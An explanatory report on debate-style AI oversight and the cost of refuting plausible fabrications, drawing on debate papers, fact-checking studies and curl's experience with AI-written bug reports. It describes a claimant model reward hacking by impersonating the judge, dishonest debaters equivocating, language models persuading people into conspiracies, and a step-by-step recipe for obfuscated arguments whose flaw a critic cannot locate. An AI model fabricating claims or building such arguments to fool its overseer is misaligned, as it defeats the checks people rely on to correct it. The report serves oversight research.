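# Who should bear the cost of refuting plausible fabrications in adversarial AI oversight

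## Debate-style oversight and the costs of refuting a claim

Debate-style oversight is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check for themselves. One AI system makes a claim, another attacks it, and a judge (a person or a weaker AI model) decides which side wins. Developers then use the verdict as a reward in training. The method is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to give AI systems accurate feedback when the people giving it have limited skill and time. Researchers call the two sides prover and estimator, or Alice and Bob, among other names, but this report uses claimant and critic throughout.

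Such a method is needed because of how companies now train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's answers, and training shifts the model towards answers that score well. This works while people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that when they cannot, RLHF trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are. Shah, Irpan and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap between a system and its overseer widens (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025), so their employer, Google DeepMind, plans to use AI to help with oversight.

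*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project. The project involves many choices with more than one plausible option and some unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. Someone who reads only the finished paper may have no way to notice that the agent broke such a rule. The judge in debate-style oversight is a person or an older model, and is weaker than the model it judges because no stronger judge is available.

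### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the original game, a zero-sum contest between two agents. Both see a question, and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, perhaps with instructions to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.

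"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two agents debating where the judge should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent has nothing more to say that it expects would change the judge's mind. Neither agent lists everything relevant about beaches and temperatures. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows a single branch until it reaches something the judge can assess.

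Debate depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an agent that lies should expect to lose, and training a model against copies of itself should push it towards honesty. Irving and colleagues had some reason to think so, because a lie has to fit the facts around it. Suppose two people debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and the honest one says that a green spot is the cat's eye. The liar can call it a blade of grass, but then there should be more green just above or below it, and the liar has to explain why there is none.

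The 2018 paper's one experiment used images of handwritten digits. A judge that saw six random pixels named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of images. This is a large advantage, but the players could not fake a pixel, and each ran 10,000 simulated continuations before every move. The experiment therefore tested only players with enough computing power to search thoroughly, and it leaves open how debate would turn out with less.

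*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which one Google model plays both claimant and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. The claimant writes a solution, the critic writes a short attack on it, and a smaller model, which stays fixed during training, judges whether the final answer is right. The researchers sample the judge's verdict eight times. The claimant's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. If six of the eight votes favour the claimant, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

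A claimant trained without a critic learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text impersonating the judge or a critic, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. However, debate needed more training steps, and half of each batch went to training the critic.

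Some versions of debate drop the zero-sum payoff. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a design in which the critic may agree with the claimant and both can win.

### One flaw is enough

Irving and colleagues (2018) wanted a single demonstrated flaw to defeat an argument, even if the debater making it had made several other points. In school and college debating, by contrast, judges treat an unanswered point as conceded, as Garner explains in *Argument Talk*, a column of advice for litigators. Debaters respond by "spreading", which means making many quick points in the hope that the other side will run out of time. A weak point takes a few seconds to make, and answering it uses up some of the opponent's fixed speaking time. Under the 2018 rule, an extra weak point is a liability because it gives the critic one more place to attack.

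The rule also applies to the critic. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in which one agent says that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the *first* mistake. By saying "first", the critic accepts everything before the lemma and cannot object to an earlier step if this objection fails. The judge needs to follow only the dispute about that lemma.

The rule suits a chain of reasoning better than a conclusion drawn from many weak indications, which one bad item should not overturn. For such conclusions, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point so that critics can attack only the overstated ones. Human judges may also resist the rule and keep believing a moving argument after another one beside it has been refuted. Michael and colleagues dropped a related rule, under which a judge automatically votes against anyone caught in a lie, because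 honest human debaters sometimes misread their material. Their judges usually penalised obvious lies heavily anyway.

### Four costs and three burdens

A one-flaw rule reduces how much the critic has to say. It does nothing about how much the critic has to read before it knows what to say, and for that reason "the cost of refutation" is too coarse a phrase. A disputed claim involves four costs:

- **Production** is the cost of making the claim and whatever the claimant offers in support.
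- **Search** is the cost of finding the flaw.
- **Demonstration** is the cost of showing the flaw to the judge, once someone has found it.
- **Judging** is the cost of reaching a verdict.

"Who bears the cost" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to three burdens. The burden of work is the duty to search for the flaw or to supply support that makes the search easier. The burden of risk falls on the side that loses under a default rule when neither side establishes its case. The burden of payment falls on the side charged after the verdict for costs that the other side ran up. A rule-maker can assign these burdens separately. For example, the critic might do the searching, and the claimant might repay the critic whenever the flaw turns out to be real.

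In the Kenton experiment, the critic does the work. It can search for flaws in private reasoning without losing reward, but it must demonstrate them in a visible attack that has a word limit. The developer pays for the computing either way.

### A report with 64 steps

Suppose an AI agent submits a research report whose conclusion depends on all 64 of its steps, each a citation, data reading, calculation or inference. All but one are sound. The exception is a plausible fabrication, such as a finding attributed to a study that never reported it, worded as confidently as the rest. Assume also that every step takes equal effort to check and, generously, that a check always gives the right answer.

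Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, one expert argues for an answer and the judge can question the expert, but there is no opponent. In their version, the expert must defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes it a worst case of RLHF. Everyday use of AI already looks similar. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) says that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy.

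Under consultancy, the judge has to search the report for the flaw. If it has time to check eight steps chosen at random, it has a one in eight chance of finding the fabricated one. If it keeps checking in random order, it needs 32.5 checks on average to find the flaw, and all 64 to clear a sound report. The judge can ask the claimant for help, but a claimant trying to win has no reason to point out the fabrication at step 41.

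Under debate, the critic does this reading and names step 41, which the judge then checks. Naming one step out of 64 takes six bits, since 64 is two to the sixth power. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind for computations made of simple logic gates. The claimant writes down the output of every gate, the critic points to one, and the judge reads the pointer plus three more bits for the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. The judge therefore reads nine bits for 64 gates and about 23 for a million. But the theorem counts only what the judge reads. It assumes debaters have unlimited computing power, so it leaves out the work of finding the error.

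| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Claimant writes 64 steps | Claimant writes 64 steps |
| Search | Judge, up to 64 checks | Critic, up to 64 checks |
| Demonstration | None needed if the judge finds the flaw | Critic names step 41 and explains the fault |
| Judging | Judge weighs whatever it has found | Judge checks one step |
| If nobody finds the flaw | Judge accepts a falsehood | Judge accepts a falsehood and the critic loses |

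Michael and colleagues measured part of this difference with people. Judges answered questions about short stories they had not read, relying on experts who had read them and could quote from them. The judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. In about half of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Debates were 68% as long as consultancies, but this saved time only for the judge, because a debate needs two experts to read the story and a consultancy needs one. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the researchers found no significant difference between the two formats, which they attributed partly to the model's weakness at arguing for wrong answers.

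A debate also lets the judge hear the case for both answers, which might help even if nobody refuted anything. To isolate the contribution of refutation, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compares debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer and neither side responds to the other.

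The critic's search can be shorter than it is here. Li and colleagues consider a claim that is true if most published papers in a field support it. If the claimant lists two-thirds of the papers as support and the claim is false, at least a quarter of the listed papers do not belong there. Checking ten at random would find one of these about 94% of the time. But if the claimant lists 50 papers out of 99, a single bad paper reverses the result, so the critic has to check all 50. The 64-step report is fragile in the same way.

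### Is refutation systematically dearer?

For a plausible fabrication, the question is whether finding and demonstrating the flaw generally takes more work than producing it. Production should count only the extra work of fabricating. The claimant in the example wrote 63 honest steps and invented one, perhaps in a single sentence, while the critic may have to check all 64. By that measure, refutation seems to take far more work, unless checking a step is much easier than inventing one that fits its neighbours.

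The size of the gap probably matters more than its direction. If refutation takes ten times as much computation as fabrication, a developer can give the critic ten times the computing budget. If the ratio grows exponentially with the length of the argument, no budget will be enough. The critic also has to read sound reports. If one report in a hundred contains a fabrication, the critic checks about 6,400 steps for each flaw it finds, and that number rises as claimants become more honest. Irving and colleagues worried about such a cycle, in which honest agents lose the ability to point out lies and lying then works again for a while.

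Letting a claim stand unless the critic refutes it is sensible when the critic can feasibly search for flaws, because failure to refute the claim is then good evidence that it is true. When the search is infeasible, the same rule rewards fabrication. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, raise this worry about obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting falsehoods is also the worse mistake in training, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward.

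A rule-maker who doubts that the critic has the resources to refute fabrications could require the claimant to supply easily checked support, reject unproved claims, or penalize the claimant when a fabrication is found. Rejecting unproved claims is the most drastic option, because an honest claimant with 64 sound steps would lose whenever it lacked the resources to prove them all, and a critic could win without finding an error.

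## What it costs people to debunk false claims

In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote on Twitter that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. He had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and had then watched a political talk show featuring Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister. People now call the remark Brandolini's law, but it was an adage, and the factor of ten was not based on any measurement. The French economist Frédéric Bastiat made the same complaint in 1845, when he wrote that his adversaries could state a half-truth in very few words, while showing that it was incomplete took "long and dry dissertations".

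In *Brandolini's Law*, Itamar calls the law a general observation that is sometimes wrong and offers a safer version, that bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create. This version is probably true, but it leaves open how much more energy refuting takes.

One well-known case suggests that debunking false claims can take far more than ten times as long as making them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Jeff Yates, a disinformation journalist at Radio-Canada, checked a popular YouTube video in which a pineapple importer spread medical misinformation. Yates said that the video took 15 minutes to make and the fact-check took three days, or 96 times as long if each day is eight hours. However, the 15 minutes presumably leave out the time the importer spent picking up the claims, and the three days cover much more than finding errors. Yates checked every claim in the video, phoned experts,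 transcribed the interviews and wrote an article that people would want to read. A critic in a debate could have stopped at the first error that invalidated the video's conclusion.

### How long fact-checks take

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) reports that professional fact-checkers can need several hours or days for one claim, citing work published in 2015 and 2017. Its example is a claim about job gains under Presidents Trump and Obama. To check it, a journalist has to find the numbers, possibly in many sources, decide which sources are reliable, and compare the numbers.

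Those hours may also include work that a critic would never do. In interviews reported in NYU's *True or false*, fact-checkers said they select a claim, put it in context, consult data and experts, write up the result, settle on a rating and then try to get the report to readers. Only the middle steps resemble a critic's search for a flaw.

Fact-checkers choose what to check, and they have little reason to spend a day on a claim that is obviously false or that nobody cares about. The time they spend on a claim is therefore probably longer than an average falsehood takes to refute. It may be closer to the time a plausible fabrication takes, because plausible fabrications are not obviously false.

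*Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020) describes an experiment in which the time volunteers took to check claims fell into two clusters. The paper explains that this is most likely because common sense settles some claims, such as a report of a shark swimming on a Houston freeway, while others need detailed investigation. The volunteers were also poor at judging how difficult a claim was, and their ratings of difficulty did not correspond well to their accuracy. This makes effort hard to ration, because checkers need to know which claims are hard in order to save time for them.

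Claims about numbers in a database can be much faster to check. *Scrutinizer* (2020) timed people who checked such claims in 20-minute sessions, some by hand and some with specialized software. On one claim, a person working by hand took 203 seconds and the slower of the software users took 66. The researchers measured a claim's complexity by counting the elements of the database query needed to verify it. At equal complexity, the software more than halved the average time, and people using it checked claims with 11 elements faster than the others checked claims with six. In both groups, a majority vote of any three checkers was always right. These times cover only the checking itself, with the relevant data already available, which may explain much of the difference between three minutes and three days.

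A published correction also has many readers. If a fact-check takes eight hours and 100,000 people read it, that is about 0.3 seconds of checking per reader. But getting people to read it is difficult. Few people seek out fact-checks, and some large platforms have cut back the systems that showed them next to doubtful posts, as Altay, Andı and colleagues note in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (2025).

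### Bug reports at the curl project

The curl project is a closer parallel to AI oversight, because its developers have had to judge a stream of claims written by AI. curl is free software for transferring data over the internet, and its developers estimate that it has around thirty billion installations. Anyone can report a suspected security vulnerability, and from 2019 the project ran a bug bounty that paid reporters for genuine finds. The reporter is the claimant, and a small team of experienced developers has to act as both critic and judge.

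In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the project was receiving about two security reports a week. About 20% were AI "slop", meaning worthless machine-written text, and about 5% of the year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people for perhaps 30 minutes each, and sometimes for as long as three hours. That is 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report, or 30 to 240 person-hours per genuine vulnerability. Stenberg estimated these times without a log, and the worthless reports may have taken close to the minimum. Later in 2025, in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, he wrote that the team quickly dismissed most reports, although assessing one could take anything from hours to several days.

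The worst reports were entirely fabricated. Stenberg (2026) examines one in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for a talk. The report blamed a function that did not exist, described a crash that did not happen, and included a made-up debugger session.

The bounty made such reports worth a try. curl had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each. Someone who spends a dollar generating a report profits on average if its chance of success is better than about one in 1,100, and a rejection costs nothing more. Stenberg tried several remedies before ending the payments. According to LWN, a news site for Linux and free software, curl added a form that required reporters to declare their use of AI, and people answered honestly for three or four reports. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree. Others suggested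 a fee that curl would refund for a proper report, so that careless reporters would pay. Stenberg expected a fee to slow them significantly but thought it hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne, the platform that handled its reports, had a way to collect one.

ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* reports that curl received seven submissions within sixteen hours in January 2026. At the end of that month, curl announced that it was ending the bounty. Reports then fell substantially. But the team had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, and Stenberg acknowledges in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the move may explain part of the drop. curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

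Reports to curl came back in greater numbers than before, but now they were mostly good. By April, the share confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%, and volume was about twice the 2025 rate (*High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). That share was at or above its level before the flood of AI reports. In May, when curl was getting more than one report a day, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that working through them filled almost all his days. Starting one weekend in October, about ten arrived each day, and sorting them out took most of the week, according to his weekly letter of October 24, 2026. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that every report of recent months had involved AI to some extent. Many came with a working reproducer, code that triggers the problem. Building one used to be among the hardest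 parts of a reporter's job and now takes "a prompt or two".

So accurate reports strained the curl team more than nonsense had. Stenberg says in his slides that each issue takes hours to days of work and that better reports take longer. Curl is evidence that AI produces falsehoods faster than people can refute them only if one looks at 2025. By late 2026, AI was producing claims of every kind faster than about seven people could judge them, and true claims needed judging as much as false ones.

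In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for security flaws, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and classed three as not bugs at all. The last was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Counted strictly, 40 of the 45 were not vulnerabilities, but 41 of the reports had found a real problem of some kind. curl had also recently raised its bar for what counts as a minor vulnerability, so some of the 40 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

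The most lopsided cost comparison in Stenberg's slides comes from Contrast Security, a security company. An AI scan of a 1.8-million-line program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes of an engineer's time per finding, reviewing them all would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The half hour is an assumption, and the calculation does not separate true findings from false ones, so it does not show how much of the review cost would go toward refutation.

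curl has since looked for ways to spread the work or hand some of it back. Since October 26, 2026 it has asked for reports of low and medium severity to be filed in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, does not expect this to reduce the work per report, but hopes that more people will share it. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also tells reporters to explain the issue briefly in their own words and not to paste in long AI-written explanations. A few minutes of the claimant's time can then save time for everyone on the team.

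| Claim | Cost of producing it | Cost of checking it | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 video | 15 minutes | Three days | Yates's own account, including interviews and writing an article |
| Claim checked by professionals | No figure | Several hours or days | Research, and probably writing for publication (Guo and colleagues) |
| One numerical claim | No figure | 203 seconds by hand, 66 with software | Checking only (*Scrutinizer*) |
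| Security report to curl, 2025 | No figure | 1.5 to 12 person-hours | Stenberg's rough estimate, for good and bad reports alike |
| Finding from an AI code scan | About 9 cents | About $36 | Computing fees against an assumed half hour of labour, for true and false findings alike |

Only the first and last rows have figures for both sides, and each relies on a guess. For the cases people complain about, these rows support Brandolini's law in that refuting a false claim takes more effort than making it. They do not support a constant factor of ten, and the checking times, which range from seconds to days, suggest that there isn't one.

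### Changing minds is a separate cost

Yates's three days and curl's person-hours went mostly into working out what was true. Persuading someone who already believes the falsehood is an additional task, and its success depends heavily on how thorough the correction is.

Short corrections from strangers do little. Altay and colleagues showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom a set of Facebook posts about COVID-19, some of them false. Some participants saw a brief comment under four of the false posts saying that the post was wrong, with or without a link to a news organisation's fact-check. The comments lowered belief and willingness to share by 0.01 to 0.17 points on a four-point scale, and most of these effects were not statistically significant. Adding the link made no significant difference. British participants hardly believed the false posts before correction, which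 left little to correct, and nobody could click through to the full fact-check.

*Fact-Checking* (Walter, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) pooled 30 studies of political misinformation with about 21,000 participants. Fact-checks moved beliefs towards the truth by 0.29 standard deviations on average, a modest effect. The effect was weaker when a fact-check refuted only part of a claim. This matters for debate because a critic who follows the one-flaw rule deliberately refutes only part of a claim.

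It seems unlikely that corrections generally strengthen false beliefs, though they may for some people. Researchers feared for some years that this would happen, and it became known as the backfire effect. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) found that conservatives who read a correction about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction came to believe more strongly that the weapons had existed. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 participants and found none that reliably produced the effect.

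AI has made it easier to tailor persuasion to each person. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued with each of them over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Each conversation took less than ten minutes and needed no human expert. But the theories were mostly familiar, such as those about the Kennedy assassination, and other people had spent decades collecting the evidence against them, so the model could find its replies in what it had already learned. The experiment therefore shows that presenting a refutation can take little time and effort once somebody has found the evidence.

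The same technique also works for falsehoods. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Arguing for the theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies, so truth had an advantage only when the model was instructed to be accurate. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments with nearly 77,000 people and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

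### When one error is enough

Refuting a fabrication may sometimes take less work than producing it, which is a good objection to the claim of asymmetry. The logic behind the one-flaw rule also holds outside debate, because one false premise breaks any deductive argument that needs it, however much effort the argument took to produce. When a fabrication includes specific details, a critic can check them. The fabricated curl report, for example, names a function that a search of the source code shows, within seconds, doesn't exist. Inventing a plausible debugger session by hand would take longer than that, so for this report Brandolini's ratio might even be reversed.

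One reason such reports took curl's team half an hour or more is that a bad argument can have a true conclusion. A report may cite a function that does not exist and still point to a real weakness nearby, and curl's users suffer if the team misses it. The team also can't ignore real but minor vulnerabilities. If it declines to register one in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, the reporter can appeal and someone else will register it. The team is therefore trying to find out whether curl is safe, not just whether the reporter has proved otherwise. The time it takes to refute a claim depends partly on whether the default is to reject a report with invented evidence or to investigate further. If the team rejected every such report without looking further, refutation would take little time, but the team would bear the risk of missing something.

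The objection is also weaker for Bastiat's half-truths, in which every sentence may be accurate. Most of the 45 OSS-Scanner reports were half-truths that described real bugs but overstated how much they mattered. To reject one, a developer can't just point to a false line in the report and has to judge whether anyone would use curl in the odd way that triggers the bug.

### What carries over to a debate

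A debate removes some of the difficulties that human debunkers face. The judge has to read the critic's objection, so the critic doesn't need to work to reach an audience and can write a few sentences for one reader, where Yates had to write an article for the public. The judge also usually hasn't spent years believing the claim, so the studies of conspiracy theories and partisan politics probably make persuasion look harder than it would be with such a judge.

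In other ways the critic is worse off than a fact-checker. It has to assess every claim, not just the suspicious ones, because the developer wants a verdict on each. Each refutation settles only one debate rather than informing 100,000 readers, although the verdict also feeds into training and may discourage similar fabrications later.

The huge ratios in dollars apply least to debate. The code scan looks 400 times cheaper than its review because a machine did the scanning and the calculation assumes that people do the reviewing. In a debate the critic is also a machine, and search by machine may cost about as little as production by machine. The judge's time would remain expensive, particularly if the judge is human. curl's developers were swamped by reports that were largely correct but always too long, and a critic that raises forty accurate but trivial objections could do the same to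 a judge. Word limits help with the length, but the judge still has to decide which objections matter.

The persuasion experiments are harder to apply because nobody argued against GPT-4o when it talked people into conspiracy theories. Those conversations were consultancies, in which the judge hears only one side. Testing whether a critic's reply would have kept those participants from being persuaded would require experiments that present both sides to a judge.

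## Why a flaw can be easy to check but hard to find

How much work a refutation takes depends partly on the form of the claim. Suppose the 64-step report contains the false claim that no published trial of a drug found liver damage. The critic can refute it by naming one trial that did. Now suppose the report instead contains the false claim that some published trial did find liver damage, without naming the trial. The critic can only describe where it looked, and the judge has to decide whether it looked everywhere.

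Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems take, makes this contrast precise. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). An employee at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can easily check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs. But Fortnow writes that nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible group.

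The question "Is there such a group?" is in the class NP because whenever the answer is yes, there is a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a list of 300 names. The opposite question, "Is the network free of such groups?", is in the class coNP because whenever the answer is no, there is a short disproof, in this case the same list. "Short" and "quickly" mean that length and time grow polynomially, which is no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without help.

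| False claim | What refutes it | Work for the critic |
|---|---|---|
| "No 300 users are all friends" | A list of 300 who are | Possibly an enormous search |
| "Some 300 users are all friends" (no names) | A proof that every possible group fails | Possibly no short proof exists |
| "These 300 users are all friends" | One pair who aren't | At most 44,850 look-ups |

If the claimant names nobody, the critic has to rule out every group. Theorists widely believe that for some networks there is no short proof of this, or in their terms, that NP and coNP are different classes. Nobody has proved that they differ. A proof would also show that P does not equal NP, because if P equalled NP, a computer could determine in polynomial time whether the network contains such a group, and the record of its calculation would be a short proof either way.

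The false claim that no group exists always has a short refutation, but the critic may never find it. Much of the trouble with debate comes from flaws like this, which a judge could check quickly if anyone could point them out.

### When the critic has unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. Such a judge can answer the questions in P on its own. If a claimant gives it one piece of evidence, it can confirm the "yes" answers to questions in NP. When a critic can reply, the claimant wins only if there is some statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge still sides with the claimant. Each extra round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class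 of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and coNP.

They illustrate the result by counting primes. The claimant states how many primes there are in a range and how many are in each half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and the critic says which. Suppose the claimant says that there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. The dispute might go like this:

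| Range in dispute | Primes claimed | Actual primes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 18 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 7 |
| 32–47 | 5 | 4 |
| 40–47 | 4 | 3 |
| 44–47 | 2 | 1 |
| 44–45 | 1 | 0 |
| 45 | 1 | 0 |

At each of the six halvings, the judge checks that the counts for the two halves add up to the total. It then only has to notice that 45 is nine times five. Halving spares the judge far more work on larger ranges, since a thousand halvings are enough for a range covering every number of up to a thousand binary digits. But at each halving the critic must know which count is wrong, and the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps. They offer the theorem as an analogy and don't expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

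A critic who knows that step 41 of the 64-step report is fabricated can narrow the dispute in the same way, picking steps 33–64, then 33–48, 41–48, 41–44, 41–42, and finally 41. A critic who knows only that the report contains a flaw can't make even the first choice.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the critic point directly to the wrong step in the claimant's written-out computation, a method they call *cross-examination*. They define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge has to read to decide a debate correctly. For a computation with s logic gates, this number is at most log₂(s) + 3, which gives nine bits for 64 gates.

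Cross-examination also works on the judge's own reasoning. If the judge would need a long calculation to decide who won, the claimant can write it out too, and the critic can point to a wrong gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that a judge can decide any debate in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. The judge cannot do much better. A judge who reads six bits can take at most 64 positions into account, so a question that depends on more than 64 bits of input requires reading more than six. Letting the judge choose positions at random lowers the minimum by at most three bits.

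Judging therefore takes almost no work when the debaters are unlimited. Whether this remains true when they are limited is one of the paper's listed open problems.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports what happened when people played the game. Barnes told Daniel Filan, host of the AI podcast AXRP, that people who knew a lot of physics argued over physics problems in front of online workers who knew little. To find judges who were careful but couldn't work out the answers alone, the researchers accepted only people who got all five questions on a critical-reasoning test right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

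At first the dishonest debaters won by being evasive. One problem asked what happens to the water level when icebergs containing various things melt. A debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of the argument and the ice plus an air bubble in another, so a judge who saw only one part would not notice the change.

Barnes and Christiano addressed this with another kind of cross-examination. The system saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't pick the meaning that would now be convenient and has to commit to one or risk contradicting itself. People can't be copied, so in the human experiments a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead. The researchers also made several other changes to the rules, including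 a small penalty for choosing which claim to pursue.

Even after all of these changes, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step contained the error. Barnes and Christiano called these *obfuscated arguments*.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. You can know that a number isn't prime without knowing its factors. If 15 were prime, for instance, dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 would leave a remainder of 1, by Fermat's little theorem. The remainder is 4, so 15 can't be prime, and the calculation doesn't use its factors, 3 and 5. More reliable tests work for numbers as large as RSA-2048.

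The honest debater uses such a test to show that RSA-2048 has prime factors smaller than itself. The dishonest debater says that it has none, picks a number X, and makes two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

At least one of these claims is false. The dishonest debater chooses X so that each claim looks about equally likely to be the false one. To know which to attack, the honest debater would have to know something about where the factors lie. If it could reliably tell which claim is false, it could factor the number by repeating the procedure.

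The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a version with many intervals instead of two. For each interval, the claimant states that it contains no factor. At most two of these statements are wrong, and the critic can only check the intervals one at a time.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look different. The proof that a primality test works is fairly short, so if a capable critic can't find a mistake in it, there probably isn't one. Nobody would expect the same critic to find the factors of RSA-2048, so its failure to find them means little. A judge could learn to distrust any argument that depends on a notoriously hard problem. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about arguments without such a recognizable warning sign.

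### How to build an obfuscated argument

Their general recipe needs no cryptography. Suppose the claimant wants to defend the false conclusion that a training scheme raised wages. The claimant looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if the conclusion were true, but has about an even chance of being true anyway. For example, it might say that wages rose faster for people on the scheme than for others in the same industry.

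Either the subclaim is false, or it is true and the flaw is in the inference from it to the conclusion, perhaps because the scheme attracted ambitious people whose wages would have risen anyway. A critic who knows from a better study that the scheme did nothing still doesn't know whether to attack the subclaim or the inference. The claimant then defends both in the same way, with new subclaims that each have an even chance of being true.

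Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic. Call the false conclusion F, and let A be any statement with a 50% chance of being true. The claimant asserts "A" and "if A then F". In logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So exactly one of the two assertions is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true.

The claimant next defends "A" with a new 50% statement, B, by asserting "if B then A" and "if (if B then A) then A". It defends "if A then F" in the same way with a statement C. There are now four assertions:

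| What is actually true | If B then A | If (if B then A) then A | If C then (if A then F) | If (if C then (if A then F)) then (if A then F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false, B true | **False** | True | True | True |
| A false, B false | True | **False** | True | True |
| A true, C true | True | True | **False** | True |
| A true, C false | True | True | True | **False** |

Again exactly one assertion is false, and each has a one in four chance of being the false one. Splitting the argument six times gives 64 assertions, and splitting it 20 times gives more than a million, but in both cases only one is false.

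The critic is at a disadvantage because a debate follows a single branch. The claimant has to write only two new assertions per round, or 40 over 20 rounds, while the number of places where the flaw might be doubles each round. Naming the flaw after 20 rounds would still take only 20 bits. The claimant doesn't search for anything either. It doesn't need to know whether A, B or C is true, and the trick works best when it doesn't. The claimant's work grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the critic's search can grow exponentially, so giving the critic a fixed multiple of the claimant's budget won't close the gap.

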